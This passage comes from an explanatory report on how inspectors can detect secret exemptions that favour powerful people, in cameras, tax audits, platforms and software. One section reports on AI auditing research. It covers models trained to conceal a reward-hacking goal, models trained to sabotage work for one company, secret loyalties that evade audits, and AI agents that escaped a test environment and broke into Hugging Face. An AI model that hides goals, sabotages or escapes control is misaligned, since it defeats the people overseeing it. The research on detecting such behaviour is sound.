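| Officer gave a warning | 7 | 1 |
| Officer hinted at a bribe | 6 | 7 |
| Officer wrote a ticket | 0 | 0 |

Officers stopped both groups at about the same rate, but let more than half of the richer drivers go with a warning and asked seven of the eight poorer drivers for money. With so few stops, chance would produce a gap this large about 8.5% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Interviews with ten officers supported it, as nearly all of them said that rich people with connections could punish an officer for enforcing the law. The officers' fear created the exemption without anyone having to order it.

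The pilot runs may be more useful to someone planning a test. The researchers first drove without a front number plate and while apparently talking on the phone. By their count, the cars passed 89 officers who could have seen the violation and stopped the car, but none did. A planted violation can reveal favouritism only if the enforcer normally acts on that rule. A tester who sent only the expensive car might have mistaken ordinary neglect for special treatment.

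An outside tester can post content on a platform and see whether it is removed. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements that Meta had approved within a year, and reported that Meta removed identical content when regular accounts posted it. Because the content was the same, it can't explain the difference in treatment. The test doesn't show that anyone at Meta decided to exempt advertisers, since advertisements and ordinary posts may go through different checks.

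Tests like this also depend on what the platform lets outsiders see. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, Meta keeps advertisements shown in the European Union and the United Kingdom in a public library for a year, but most American ones disappear from it as soon as they stop running. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found 11,336 advertisements for services that create fake nude images of real people. It reported that Meta took no action against 1,616 of them, but the count alone doesn't show whether Meta favoured those advertisers or simply missed them.

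### The limits on planted violations

A researcher who speeds to test a camera commits the same offence as any other driver and could hurt someone. Fried and colleagues chose violations with fines below $50 and junctions where they judged the turn safe, and one of them watched every encounter. Their drivers still negotiated over bribes from a script, which could be a crime in many countries. Fake accounts usually break a platform's terms, so the platform may close them or sue. Planted posts reach real people and take up reviewers' time, which is a reason to keep them few and harmless and to delete them quickly.

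Consent removes some of these problems. In 2020 two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, let NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, test whether platforms would protect the senators' accounts from manipulation. The Associated Press reported that the researchers paid three Russian companies €300 for 337,768 fake likes, views and shares on posts including the senators', and that the accounts remained vulnerable. The centre repeated the purchases in 2025, and PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that most of the fake accounts were still active on most platforms four weeks later. The senators had every reason to help because they might have been the victims, but a councillor on a secret exemption list has no reason to lend researchers her car for a test.

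Sometimes a powerful person runs the test. Fried and colleagues mention that in the 1950s Mexico's president, Adolfo Ruiz Cortines, had his chauffeur make an illegal U-turn in the capital so that the police would have to enforce the law. A city's oversight committee could run a safer test on a closed road, or with a badly parked car. It would need legal authority to cancel the fines, because a promise not to punish the testers is also an exemption. The city should issue each fine before cancelling it, or the test won't detect favouritism at the penalty stage.

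A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A test car therefore has to look like any other car to the camera, and the operator shouldn't know when it will pass. Records requests carry a similar risk, since a city that receives a letter asking about 40 named officials may start fining them. A journalist would do better to ask for all fines from past years and pick out the officials herself.

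### Whether the people pursued turn out to be guilty

In an outcome test, the checker measures how often the enforcer was right about the people it pursued. This requires no planted violations and no record of everyone who broke the rule. Suppose a tax office examines ordinary people on moderate suspicion but politicians only when the evidence is overwhelming. It might find unpaid tax in 60% of the ordinary returns it examines and 90% of the politicians' returns. The higher rate for politicians suggests that the office requires stronger evidence before examining them.

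*Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (Gordon 2009) applied this reasoning to American officials accused of corruption. As Good Authority explains, a biased prosecutor would charge only the most obviously corrupt allies but bring even weak cases against opponents, so convicted opponents should get shorter sentences on average. Gordon found evidence of such bias under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Democrats were the more frequent targets under both presidents, so a simple count of prosecutions would have suggested that Clinton's Justice Department was biased against his own party. Sentences are an imperfect measure of bias because they also depend on judges and plea bargains.

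Outcome tests can mislead when the groups differ in risk. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example about police searches for drugs and weapons. Suppose some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying something illegal and the rest have a 1% chance, while for black drivers the figures are 50% and 1%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They apply the same standard to everyone, but 75% of searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of searches of black drivers do. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that officers searched black drivers on weaker suspicion, because the success rate depends on the risk of everyone above the cut-off, while discrimination would mean using different cut-offs for the two groups.

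The same thing happened in real data from Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. Taken alone, the success rates suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates how the chance of carrying contraband varies within each group and how high that chance must be before officers search. They estimated that Raleigh officers searched black drivers once the chance reached 6%, and white drivers once it reached 9%. The success rates were probably misleading partly because officers more often reported seeing suspected contraband before searching a black driver, and such searches usually succeed.

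The model needs data from many police departments and makes assumptions about the shape of the risk. Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler remedy in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. They compare how often the enforcer pursues each group and how often those it pursues turn out to be guilty, and draw a conclusion only if the two comparisons agree. They would conclude that a group is favoured only if the enforcer pursues its members less often and finds a larger share of those it pursues guilty.

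They prove that this combination is reliable under one main condition: as the level of suspicion rises, one group's share of the people at that level must either keep rising or keep falling. For example, if a tax office does not favour politicians and they are the riskier group, it will pursue them at least as often as other people. If they are instead the less risky group, the politicians it pursues will be guilty no more often than the other people it pursues. An office that pursues politicians less often, but finds those it pursues guilty more often, must therefore be holding them to a more lenient standard.

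Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. It indicated that 33 of 56 police agencies searched black drivers and pedestrians on weaker evidence than white ones, and that 32 did the same to Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, which could mean that there was no discrimination or that the test missed it.

The condition matters because without it both comparisons can point the same way and be wrong, as in a case Simoiu and colleagues constructed. Such a case arises when officers can judge guilt much more easily in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police searches. None of these data sets concerned powerful people, who can pay lawyers and accountants to make wrongdoing hard to recognise, so a checker shouldn't assume that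 the condition holds for them.

The test also relies on correct results. In tax, as the offshore accounts showed, an examiner who finds nothing may simply have missed it.

### What each method can reach

Outcome tests reveal little about the invented city's list, because the city never pursues the 500 cars and there are no outcomes to examine. They are better at detecting a lenient threshold. If the city fined most drivers at 11 miles per hour over the limit but councillors only at 40, every fined councillor would have been at least 40 over, and the average for other fined drivers would be far lower.

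| Where the exemption is | Matched comparison | Planted violation | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped records or an allowlist | Yes, if the checker guesses who benefits | Yes, with a favoured person's car or account | No, because nobody pursues them |
| A more generous threshold | Yes, with speeds from another source | Yes, at a speed between the two thresholds | Yes, if the enforcer still catches some of them |
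| A target that steers staff away from a group | Only by comparing that group with others | Rarely: filing a false tax return is a crime | Sometimes, if the few cases pursued uncover more |
| A review that never finishes | Yes, once the deadline for a fine has passed | Yes, with a favoured person's car or account | No, because the case has no result |
| A fine cancelled afterwards | Only if the records show cancellations | Rarely, since someone has to ask for the favour | No, and it may point the wrong way |

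Cancelled fines can reverse the result of an outcome test. If an official cancels friends' fines and records them as errors, the friends will seem to have been wrongly fined unusually often, and the checker may conclude that the city was harassing them.

A performance target can also hide an exemption from a matched comparison. Suppose a tax office avoids all complicated company returns to meet its target. A checker who compares a minister's company with similar companies will find that the office examined none of them, and will see no sign of favouritism. Comparing complicated companies with simple ones would reveal the difference in examination rates but not the reason for it.

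A test from outside can reveal an exemption, but it rarely shows where in the system the exemption is. If a councillor's car speeds past a camera three times and no fine arrives, the cause could be at any stage from the camera to the penalty.

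## Inspecting the records, the code and the model

An inspector with access to the invented city's camera system can find out directly which officials are exempt by reading its lists and running its software. But the city's staff still control much of what she sees, and they can delete a list overnight, so she should establish her legal rights and copy the records before anyone knows what she is looking for.

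### The legal power to look

An operator that grants access voluntarily can set the conditions. OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

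Public inspectors usually have stronger rights. In the United States, the GAO can demand records from federal agencies and can generally sue an agency that refuses. The Treasury's inspector general for tax can see the IRS's records, including tax returns, and subpoena documents from its contractors. But the president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, so the office may not reliably stop favours to the president. Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to examine AI in national security work, where legislatures often lack access and expertise.

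A right to inspect an agency may not extend to the company that runs its software. In Queensland a private vendor owns the camera system, so an inspector there would need to know what access the contract allows. A city buying cameras can use the contract to require the vendor to give inspectors access.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditors, but it must give them the relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. Because the audit covers the platform's duties under Article 14, the auditors could ask to see a list like Meta's. Under Article 40, regulators can make a platform explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Approved researchers can also request non-public data, but only to study risks to society as a whole, such as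 threats to elections or free expression. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

The EU's AI Act gives inspectors easier access to documents than to code. *Article 74* currently entitles them to a high-risk AI system's documentation and the data its developer used to train and test it. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. For police systems, the inspector must be a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

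In late 2026 these powers are little practical use against a police system, because the rules they would enforce don't apply yet. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this class of system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes law enforcement among the uses covered by the delay. The Act's preamble also says AI built for the administrative work of tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI, so these rules may never cover software that selects tax returns.

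### A list of every way to skip someone

The inspector next lists everything that can make the system treat one car differently from another, including allowlists, account flags, thresholds and powers to cancel a fine. The invented city's list might begin like this:

| Item | Whom it affects | Last change | Reason on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle allowlist | 1,740 number plates | Vendor's engineer, 3 March | "Update" |
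| Threshold of 11 miles per hour over the limit | Every car | City engineer, when the cameras were installed | State law |
| Longer deadline for company cars | 62,000 cars | Manager of the fines office, 9 June | Leasing firms reply slowly |
| Power to cancel a fine | Any car, at the discretion of 14 staff | Head of the fines office added two people, 20 August | New employees |

The allowlist has the vaguest reason, so she checks it against other records. The emergency services confirm that 1,190 of the plates are theirs and that another 50 belonged to vehicles they have scrapped. No emergency service recognises the remaining 500, and the vehicle register shows who owns those vehicles.

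An inspector shouldn't rely on the managers to tell her what exemptions exist, because they may not know about all of them. She can search the code for every place where it looks up a plate, an owner or a group before making a decision. She should also sort the exemptions she finds by beneficiary, because several narrow ones can add up. Each of Meta's technical corrections could look narrow on its own, but together they gave some accounts broad protection. FTX kept part of Alameda's debt in an account with no visible link to Alameda, so a search for the firm's name would have missed it.

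The history of each list matters as much as its contents. Programmers normally keep old versions of their code, but a database of exempt plates may hold only the current list. If last month's backup has 1,740 plates and today's list has 1,240, an investigator can ask who removed the other 500. She may find the answer in the change log, unless the people who edit the list can also edit the log.

### Whether the inspected code is the code in use

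Programmers write source code, and another program usually turns it into the software that runs. The city could therefore show the inspector harmless source code while its cameras run something else. The two can also differ by accident, for example when an engineer makes an urgent repair on the live system and forgets to record it.

An auditor can use a hash to check that the code she has read is the code the city runs. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. She watches the city build the software from the source code she has read, then compares the hash of the result with the hash of a program she copied from the live system. If the hashes match, she has read the right code. They can also differ for a harmless reason, because many tools insert the date into each program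 they build. Engineers can turn this off, and the city's contract can require them to.

Allowlists, thresholds and instructions to AI models are often stored outside the program, so they need separate hashes. A matching hash verifies only the version she copied. If she is investigating a speeding car that escaped a fine in March, she needs the software and settings in use on the day of the offence.

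She should also run the software herself, because if she sent the city a councillor's case, the city could secretly run a plumber's case instead and send back the plumber's fine. Goyal and colleagues studied this kind of substitution using 1,500 small AI models. They trained software to act as the examiner and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to the models' yes-or-no outputs, the software scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries it could make or how much computing power it had. When it also had access to the models' internal calculations, it averaged roughly 0.7.

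These models were far simpler than most real ones, and the researchers chose substitutes to be hard to spot, so the exact scores may not apply elsewhere. But the failure is easy to understand, because the word "fined" looks the same no matter whose case produced it. An inspector can avoid this problem by running a copy of the software on her own computer.

### Running old cases under another name

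With that copy, she can take a case from the log, change only who the person is, and run it again. This is called an identity-swap rerun. Suppose the city fined a driver for doing 52 miles per hour in a 30 zone. She keeps the speed, place and time but replaces the number plate with a councillor's. If the system treats everyone alike, the result won't change.

Suppose she reruns 10,000 logged cases that ended in a fine, giving each one a plate picked at random from the city's register. About five of those plates should be among the 500 exempt ones, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Unlike the journalist who tested the city from outside, she can tell an exempt car from one that escaped a fine by chance, because she can compare the outcomes of the same breach under two different plates.

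If the software can process 100 cases a second, she could also test the same breach with each of the 1,000,000 plates in less than three hours. That would reveal every plate the software always skips.

If the software gives consistent answers, a changed result shows that its decision depended on the person's identity. The exemption may still be lawful, since the plate might belong to an ambulance on a call. It may also be unintended, as in Colorado, where legislators escaped fines because their plates weren't linked to a registration.

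An AI model may give different answers to the same case on different runs, so the inspector should first rerun the 10,000 cases unchanged. If 30 results change in that rerun and 35 change when she replaces the plate, the difference could easily be due to chance. She can then run each of the 35 cases several more times, because an exempt plate should escape the fine every time.

If she substitutes one councillor's plate in 10,000 randomly chosen cases and no result changes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such cases would change. The test could still miss a narrow exemption. If the software spared the councillor only on the road past her house, and that road accounted for one in 100,000 logged cases, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including a case from it.

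Even after a name is changed, a model that reads tax returns might recognise a minister by her address or employer, but changing those could alter facts that properly affect her tax. The inspector can change one detail at a time to see which affects the model's output. Changing identifying details won't reveal a rule that names nobody, such as a setting that favours any return with income from more than 300 businesses.

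The biggest weakness of a rerun is that it can only use cases in the log. If the cameras drop the councillors' records at the roadside, those records never reach the log. A rerun that starts from the database would then fine a councillor as readily as anyone else, and so miss the exemption. To test the missing stage, the inspector has to feed photographs into the camera software and follow each test case through the address search and human review, because the exemption could be in any of these stages.

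### What the system left out

Most logs record what a system did but not what it passed over. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes recording both. The paper draws on the history of imperial China, where officials who controlled which papers reached the emperor could steer his decisions without openly defying him. Software that gathers the evidence for a human decision has similar influence over it.

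Niu calls the proposed record "negative provenance". For a system that flags possible welfare fraud, the record would show which sources and personal details went into each case, which ones the system found but excluded or gave less weight, and which it cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard reason code. A reviewer could then notice if the system regularly left out the same kind of evidence, without seeing inside the model.

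Niu does not report testing the proposal on a working system, but the basic check is routine in accounting. Suppose a camera counts 41,200 cars. The city records 39,900 as within the limit, 610 as having unreadable plates, 90 as emergency vehicles and 580 as sent for review. These add up to 41,180, so the inspector can ask what happened to the other 20.

A dishonest official could make the total correct by recording the 20 cars as unreadable, so she also needs to check the photographs. There would then be 630 "unreadable" plates. If she looks at 100 of them at random, she has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that is clear. In a city that followed California's rule on destroying photographs, she would have only five business days to take this sample.

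Without such a record, she can learn little from a lack of complaints. As Niu points out, an office that solves its problems and one that conceals them can look the same from outside. Niu also studied ten countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that AI failures were less likely to appear in a public database as a country's government put more of its services online. But the database records only failures that became public, so the study can't show whether there were fewer failures or whether more never became public.

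### Examining an AI model

If an AI model makes some of the decisions, the inspector should begin with its instructions and training data, because she can read both. She can search them for the names, companies and addresses of officials and their relatives. She should also check whether officials escaped fines more often than other people in the training data. For example, councillors might have escaped a fine in 95% of the examples and other drivers in 20%.

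Next she has to examine the model itself. Researchers test methods for this in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and other people try to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known game. They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, even by exploiting flaws in the grading, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

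*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had access to the model's internal values and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. This suggests that access matters, but with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could have affected the result.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the Marks game many times. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and combined their findings. Tools for searching the training data and looking inside the model were essential to the agent's success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar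 model.

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two resemble favouritism: giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue. Tools for looking inside the models did less well overall and sometimes misled the investigator. The average success rate across tools was 22% on the hardest group of models.

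The investigator in AuditBench couldn't search the training data, which had been so useful in the earlier Marks game. That may be why these results seem to conflict with that game, where the only team without inside access failed. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

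A model that treats one organisation differently may look normal on average. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work mainly when it was for Anthropic, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid the few conversations that revealed the other two. An inspector looking for favours to a few people should therefore read the most suspicious cases herself. Real favouritism may be harder to find, since nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide.

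*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model rarely exposed a secret loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured. Theoretical work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing can find some kinds of concealed behaviour.

### How much access inspectors need

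How much access an inspector needs depends on what they are checking. Goyal and colleagues found that for comparing a model's average results for two groups, extra test cases and computing power helped much more than seeing inside the model. An operator who refuses to hand over a model could therefore offer unlimited test runs for that comparison. But when the inspector had to tell whether the operator was reporting the model's real answers, seeing only the answers was not enough, however many tests were run.

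They also tested software that tries to detect when a language model is lying. The software detected lies much better when it had access to one layer of the model's internal calculations, but access to more layers added little. On kinds of lie that weren't in its training data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A hidden exemption is also likely to differ from the training data, so if such a tool detects no lying, that is weak evidence that no exemption exists.

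To look for a hidden exemption, an inspector needs the lists and their history, the case logs, a running copy of the software and, for an AI model, its instructions and training data. Access to the model's internal values helps but can't replace the rest. If she finds no exemption even with all of this, she can report only that she found none in the places she examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

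Operators have good reasons to be cautious about granting access. A competitor could profit from a vendor's code, and criminals could use a list of undercover cars to identify police officers. Tax authorities have to protect their selection formulas. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access to an AI model can help someone copy it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Yet Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise. The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators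 at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

The ban on working for two companies at once seems reasonable. Having employees watch inspections is riskier, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an inspector about an improper exemption while a colleague is listening. An employee could supervise the copying of files but leave the room for interviews.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few members of the inspection team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. An inspector could check undercover plates in the same way, inside a police building on a computer with no internet connection. She could leave with only a count of the plates and a note of any that didn't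 belong to a police vehicle.

Even when an inspection is confidential, someone must decide what the inspector may publish. A person who had dealt with AI companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risks can overlap with what the companies regard as trade secrets, which leads to arguments and redactions. The same would happen if a vendor claimed its exemption list was a trade secret. An independent official, not the vendor, should decide whether the details stay confidential. In any case, the inspector should be free to publish how many exemptions had no legal basis, and to state what the operator withheld from her or removed from her report.

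## What to publish, and how to prove equal treatment when the rules stay secret

An inspector can read a confidential rule and report on it, but everyone else has to trust the inspector. Publishing the rule would let people check for themselves, though it would also help some of them evade it. For example, if a tax office announced that it examines anyone who claims more than $5,000 of home-office costs, cheats would claim $4,900.

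The secrecy that protects the $5,000 threshold would also hide an instruction to skip the finance minister. Cheats who learned the threshold could change their returns to stay below it, but learning about the minister's exemption wouldn't help them, because it applies only to the minister. An operator therefore often has a good reason to hide how it detects breaches, but seldom has one to hide whom it exempts, with undercover police cars the main exception.

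### Secret law and secret formulas

American freedom of information law draws nearly the same distinction. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The retailer Sears wanted memos from the chief lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints against unions and employers. The memos told regional offices whether to bring a case, and why.

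The Court ordered the agency to release memos explaining its decisions not to bring a case. Those decisions ended the matter, so the memos were in effect the law for the people who had complained, and Congress had not wanted agencies to have "secret law". Memos that supported bringing a case could stay confidential because lawyers had written them to prepare for a dispute the board had yet to decide.

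Under the ruling, the public could read the reasons for leaving someone alone but not the reasons for pursuing someone. That helps people looking for exemptions, but only if somebody has written the reasons down, and nobody writes a memo when software skips a number plate. A requester could argue that an allowlist is an instruction to staff, which the statute also makes public, but an allowlist instructs a computer, not a person. The agency could also rely on a separate exception for enforcement guidelines whose disclosure would help people break the law.

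The formulas used to select tax returns for audit have stronger protection. In 1981, after a couple sued the IRS for data behind its formula, Congress amended section 6103 of the tax code. Federal law no longer requires the IRS to disclose its selection standards if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

That wording protects the $5,000 figure, but it could also protect a favour. The hypothetical setting that subtracts points from any return with income from more than 300 businesses is a standard for selecting returns, so the IRS could probably refuse to release it. The public would then depend on the Treasury's inspector general or the GAO to find it.

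### What European courts have made governments reveal

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from many public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legislation violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life.

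The government had withheld the model from the judges too, so they couldn't check its account of how SyRI worked. They objected that the law had too few safeguards to make up for the secrecy, but they did not hold that every fraud model must be public. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* adds that the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination. The system would never have scored a fraudster in a prosperous suburb. An examiner who read only the risk model would not have noticed this structural neglect.

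Spain's highest court went further and ordered the release of source code. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether electricity customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable people. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code in 2018, and two lower courts had rejected its request.

The government's best argument was that disclosure would create a security risk. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reported that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious, and an attacker might use BOSCO to reach tax data or records of victims of gender-based violence. The judges didn't dispute this, but they reasoned that a risk common to all programs can't justify refusing access, because then no citizen could ever obtain any code. They added that outside scrutiny can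 also reveal weaknesses early. The government's copyright mattered less than usual because it had created the program for a public task, not to compete in a market. If the government feared misuse, it could require Civio to promise confidentiality.

Civio already had the right to a technical description and test results. The Tribunal Supremo held that these were not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law. The worry was reasonable, since Civio had found errors in 2019 that kept eligible people from getting the discount, as it recalls in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

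A tax office could still argue that its case is different. The conditions for the discount are in published regulations, so BOSCO's code contained little that a cheat could use. Spain's transparency law also has an exception for inspection and control. The judges rejected it here because nobody had explained why it applied, but a tax office could easily explain that. The judges also gave weight to the fact that no independent authority supervised such programs, so the case for public code may be weaker where an inspector has full access. Civio won, but its *Management Report 2025* says it was still waiting for the code at the end of that year.

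The Polish dispute was about software that has assigned cases to judges at random since 2018, partly to stop court presidents from choosing a judge to suit the case. Picking a friendly judge can spare a defendant as effectively as an allowlist. The justice ministry refused to disclose the algorithm. In 2021, after campaigners had been asking for almost four years, the Supreme Administrative Court accepted that the algorithm could be public information, according to DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*.

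*Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021) describes how the software scores each judge by how much their workload counts against giving them the case, puts the judges with the lowest scores in a pool, and picks one with a hardware random-number generator. The ministry's later description, gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), covers the version that went live in June 2025. A defendant can learn from these documents how a draw should work, but not whether the draw in their own case worked that way, and nobody can check by repeating a draw that used hardware random numbers.

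The software once drew all three judges on a panel at random, but since October 2025 it has drawn only the one who leads the case. 300Polityka (2025) reports that the court's president sets the rules for choosing the other two. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said judges had been running between hearings and cases had dragged on. That is a good reason for the change, but it also makes it easier for a court president to do someone a favour.

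### The EU's closed register

The EU's AI Act will require developers to register high-risk AI systems in an EU database, and public bodies to register their use of them. Most entries will be public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

Even the closed entries will leave out the short description of a system's data and logic that developers must provide for public ones. Because these rules were delayed, regulators can't expect much from the register before December 2027. A camera that only measures speed and reads plates may not count as high-risk.

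There are reasons to hide some details of police systems, but it is hard to see why regulators should get less information about these systems than the public gets about a system that sorts job applications.

### What an operator can publish safely

An operator can disclose that a system exists without helping anyone evade it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

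An operator can also publish the categories of exemption, the number of vehicles in each, who approves them, and how often recorded breaches lead to fines. If the invented city had no secret list, its yearly table might look like this:

| Category | Legal basis | Vehicles exempt | Who approves | Breaches recorded | Fines issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles | Statute, only while on a call | 1,190 | The emergency service, then an inspector | 8,200 | 140 |
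| Undercover police cars | The same statute | 20 to 50 | The police chief, then an inspector | Withheld | Withheld |
| Cars of councillors and senior officials | None | 0 | Nobody | 62 | 50 |
| All other cars | None | 0 | Nobody | 125,000 | 100,000 |

No driver could use this table to get away with speeding, yet it answers most of the four questions an examiner should ask about an exemption. It would also make the secret list harder to maintain. The city would have to leave the 500 cars out or add them to a category where they don't belong. If it counted them as ambulances, for example, the ambulance service could notice that the total was wrong. If the software recorded the officials' breaches but didn't fine them, the table would show 62 breaches and no fines. If it skipped the officials before recording anything, the table would show no breaches by them in a whole year, which would also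 look odd.

A published number is useful even when it is false, because people can compare it with their own count. The Russian newspaper's count of officials' flashing lights was news only because it exceeded the published limit.

Small numbers can reveal police plans. If a city reported three undercover cars in May and nine in June, a drug dealer might guess that the police were planning something, so the city should publish a range once a year. Several bodies that can't share their records can still produce a joint total. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which deals with secret surveillance orders, describes how courts, police and companies can compute statistics together without showing one another their records.

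Whether to publish the speed threshold is harder to decide. If drivers know that the cameras ignore anything less than 11 miles per hour over the limit, some will drive at 10 over. California published its threshold anyway. An operator that wants to keep its threshold secret could instead use cryptography to prove that it is the same for everyone.

### Sealing the rule in advance

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares it to a sealed envelope. The city's computer calculates a short code from the file containing the rule and a long random number, called the opening key. The city publishes the code and keeps the file and the key. If a court later orders the city to produce them, the court can repeat the calculation and check whether the code matches.

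This is much like the hash an inspector uses to check software, except that it includes a random number. If the city published a plain hash of one exempt number plate, anyone could hash all 1,000,000 registered plates in a few seconds and see which one matched. With the random number included, they would have to guess that number too, which is impractical.

Publishing a commitment also fixes the rule as of that date. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that picks its victims first and then writes a selection rule to fit their returns. It couldn't do this if it had to publish a commitment before the returns came in. Likewise, the city couldn't add a councillor to the rule after a camera caught her and claim she had always been in it.

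Each new version of the rule needs a new code, so outsiders can count the changes without reading them. Caputo proposes requiring a US agency to go through a new legal process when it changes an AI model enough to amend the rule the model applies. With commitments, an agency could not deny that it had changed the model, but it could still claim that the change was trivial.

The city might still lose the key or refuse to hand it over. A court could then punish the city and assume the missing file would have hurt the city's case, but the court would not learn what the rule had been.

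### A proof for every car

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The city can use one to show that it followed the sealed rule while keeping the rule secret.

Suppose a car does 52 miles per hour in a 30 zone. The city has already published commitment A, to its rule. It now makes commitment B, to the record of the car's plate, speed, place and time, and commitment C, to the outcome, a fine. It publishes B and C with a proof that applying the rule in A to the record in B gives the outcome in C. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software without learning the plate or the threshold. The driver gets the opening keys for B and C and can check that the record is right.

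Many such proofs use a fairly simple idea. The city's computer writes the calculation as a set of equations, such as 52 − 30 = 22, and encodes all the numbers in a polynomial. A polynomial is an expression like 3x² + 2x + 7, though the city's might have a million terms. The city commits to the polynomial before anyone knows which value of x will be used to check it.

Two different polynomials whose highest power is at most 1,000,000 can agree at no more than 1,000,000 values of x. If the check uses a value of x picked at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false calculation has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing. The city also mixes random terms into the polynomial, so nobody can learn anything about the car from the answer at that value.

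If every proof refers to the same commitment A, the city must have applied the same rule to every car. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park combine the same tools in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) to let the public check secret records against secret laws.

### When the sealed rule contains the list

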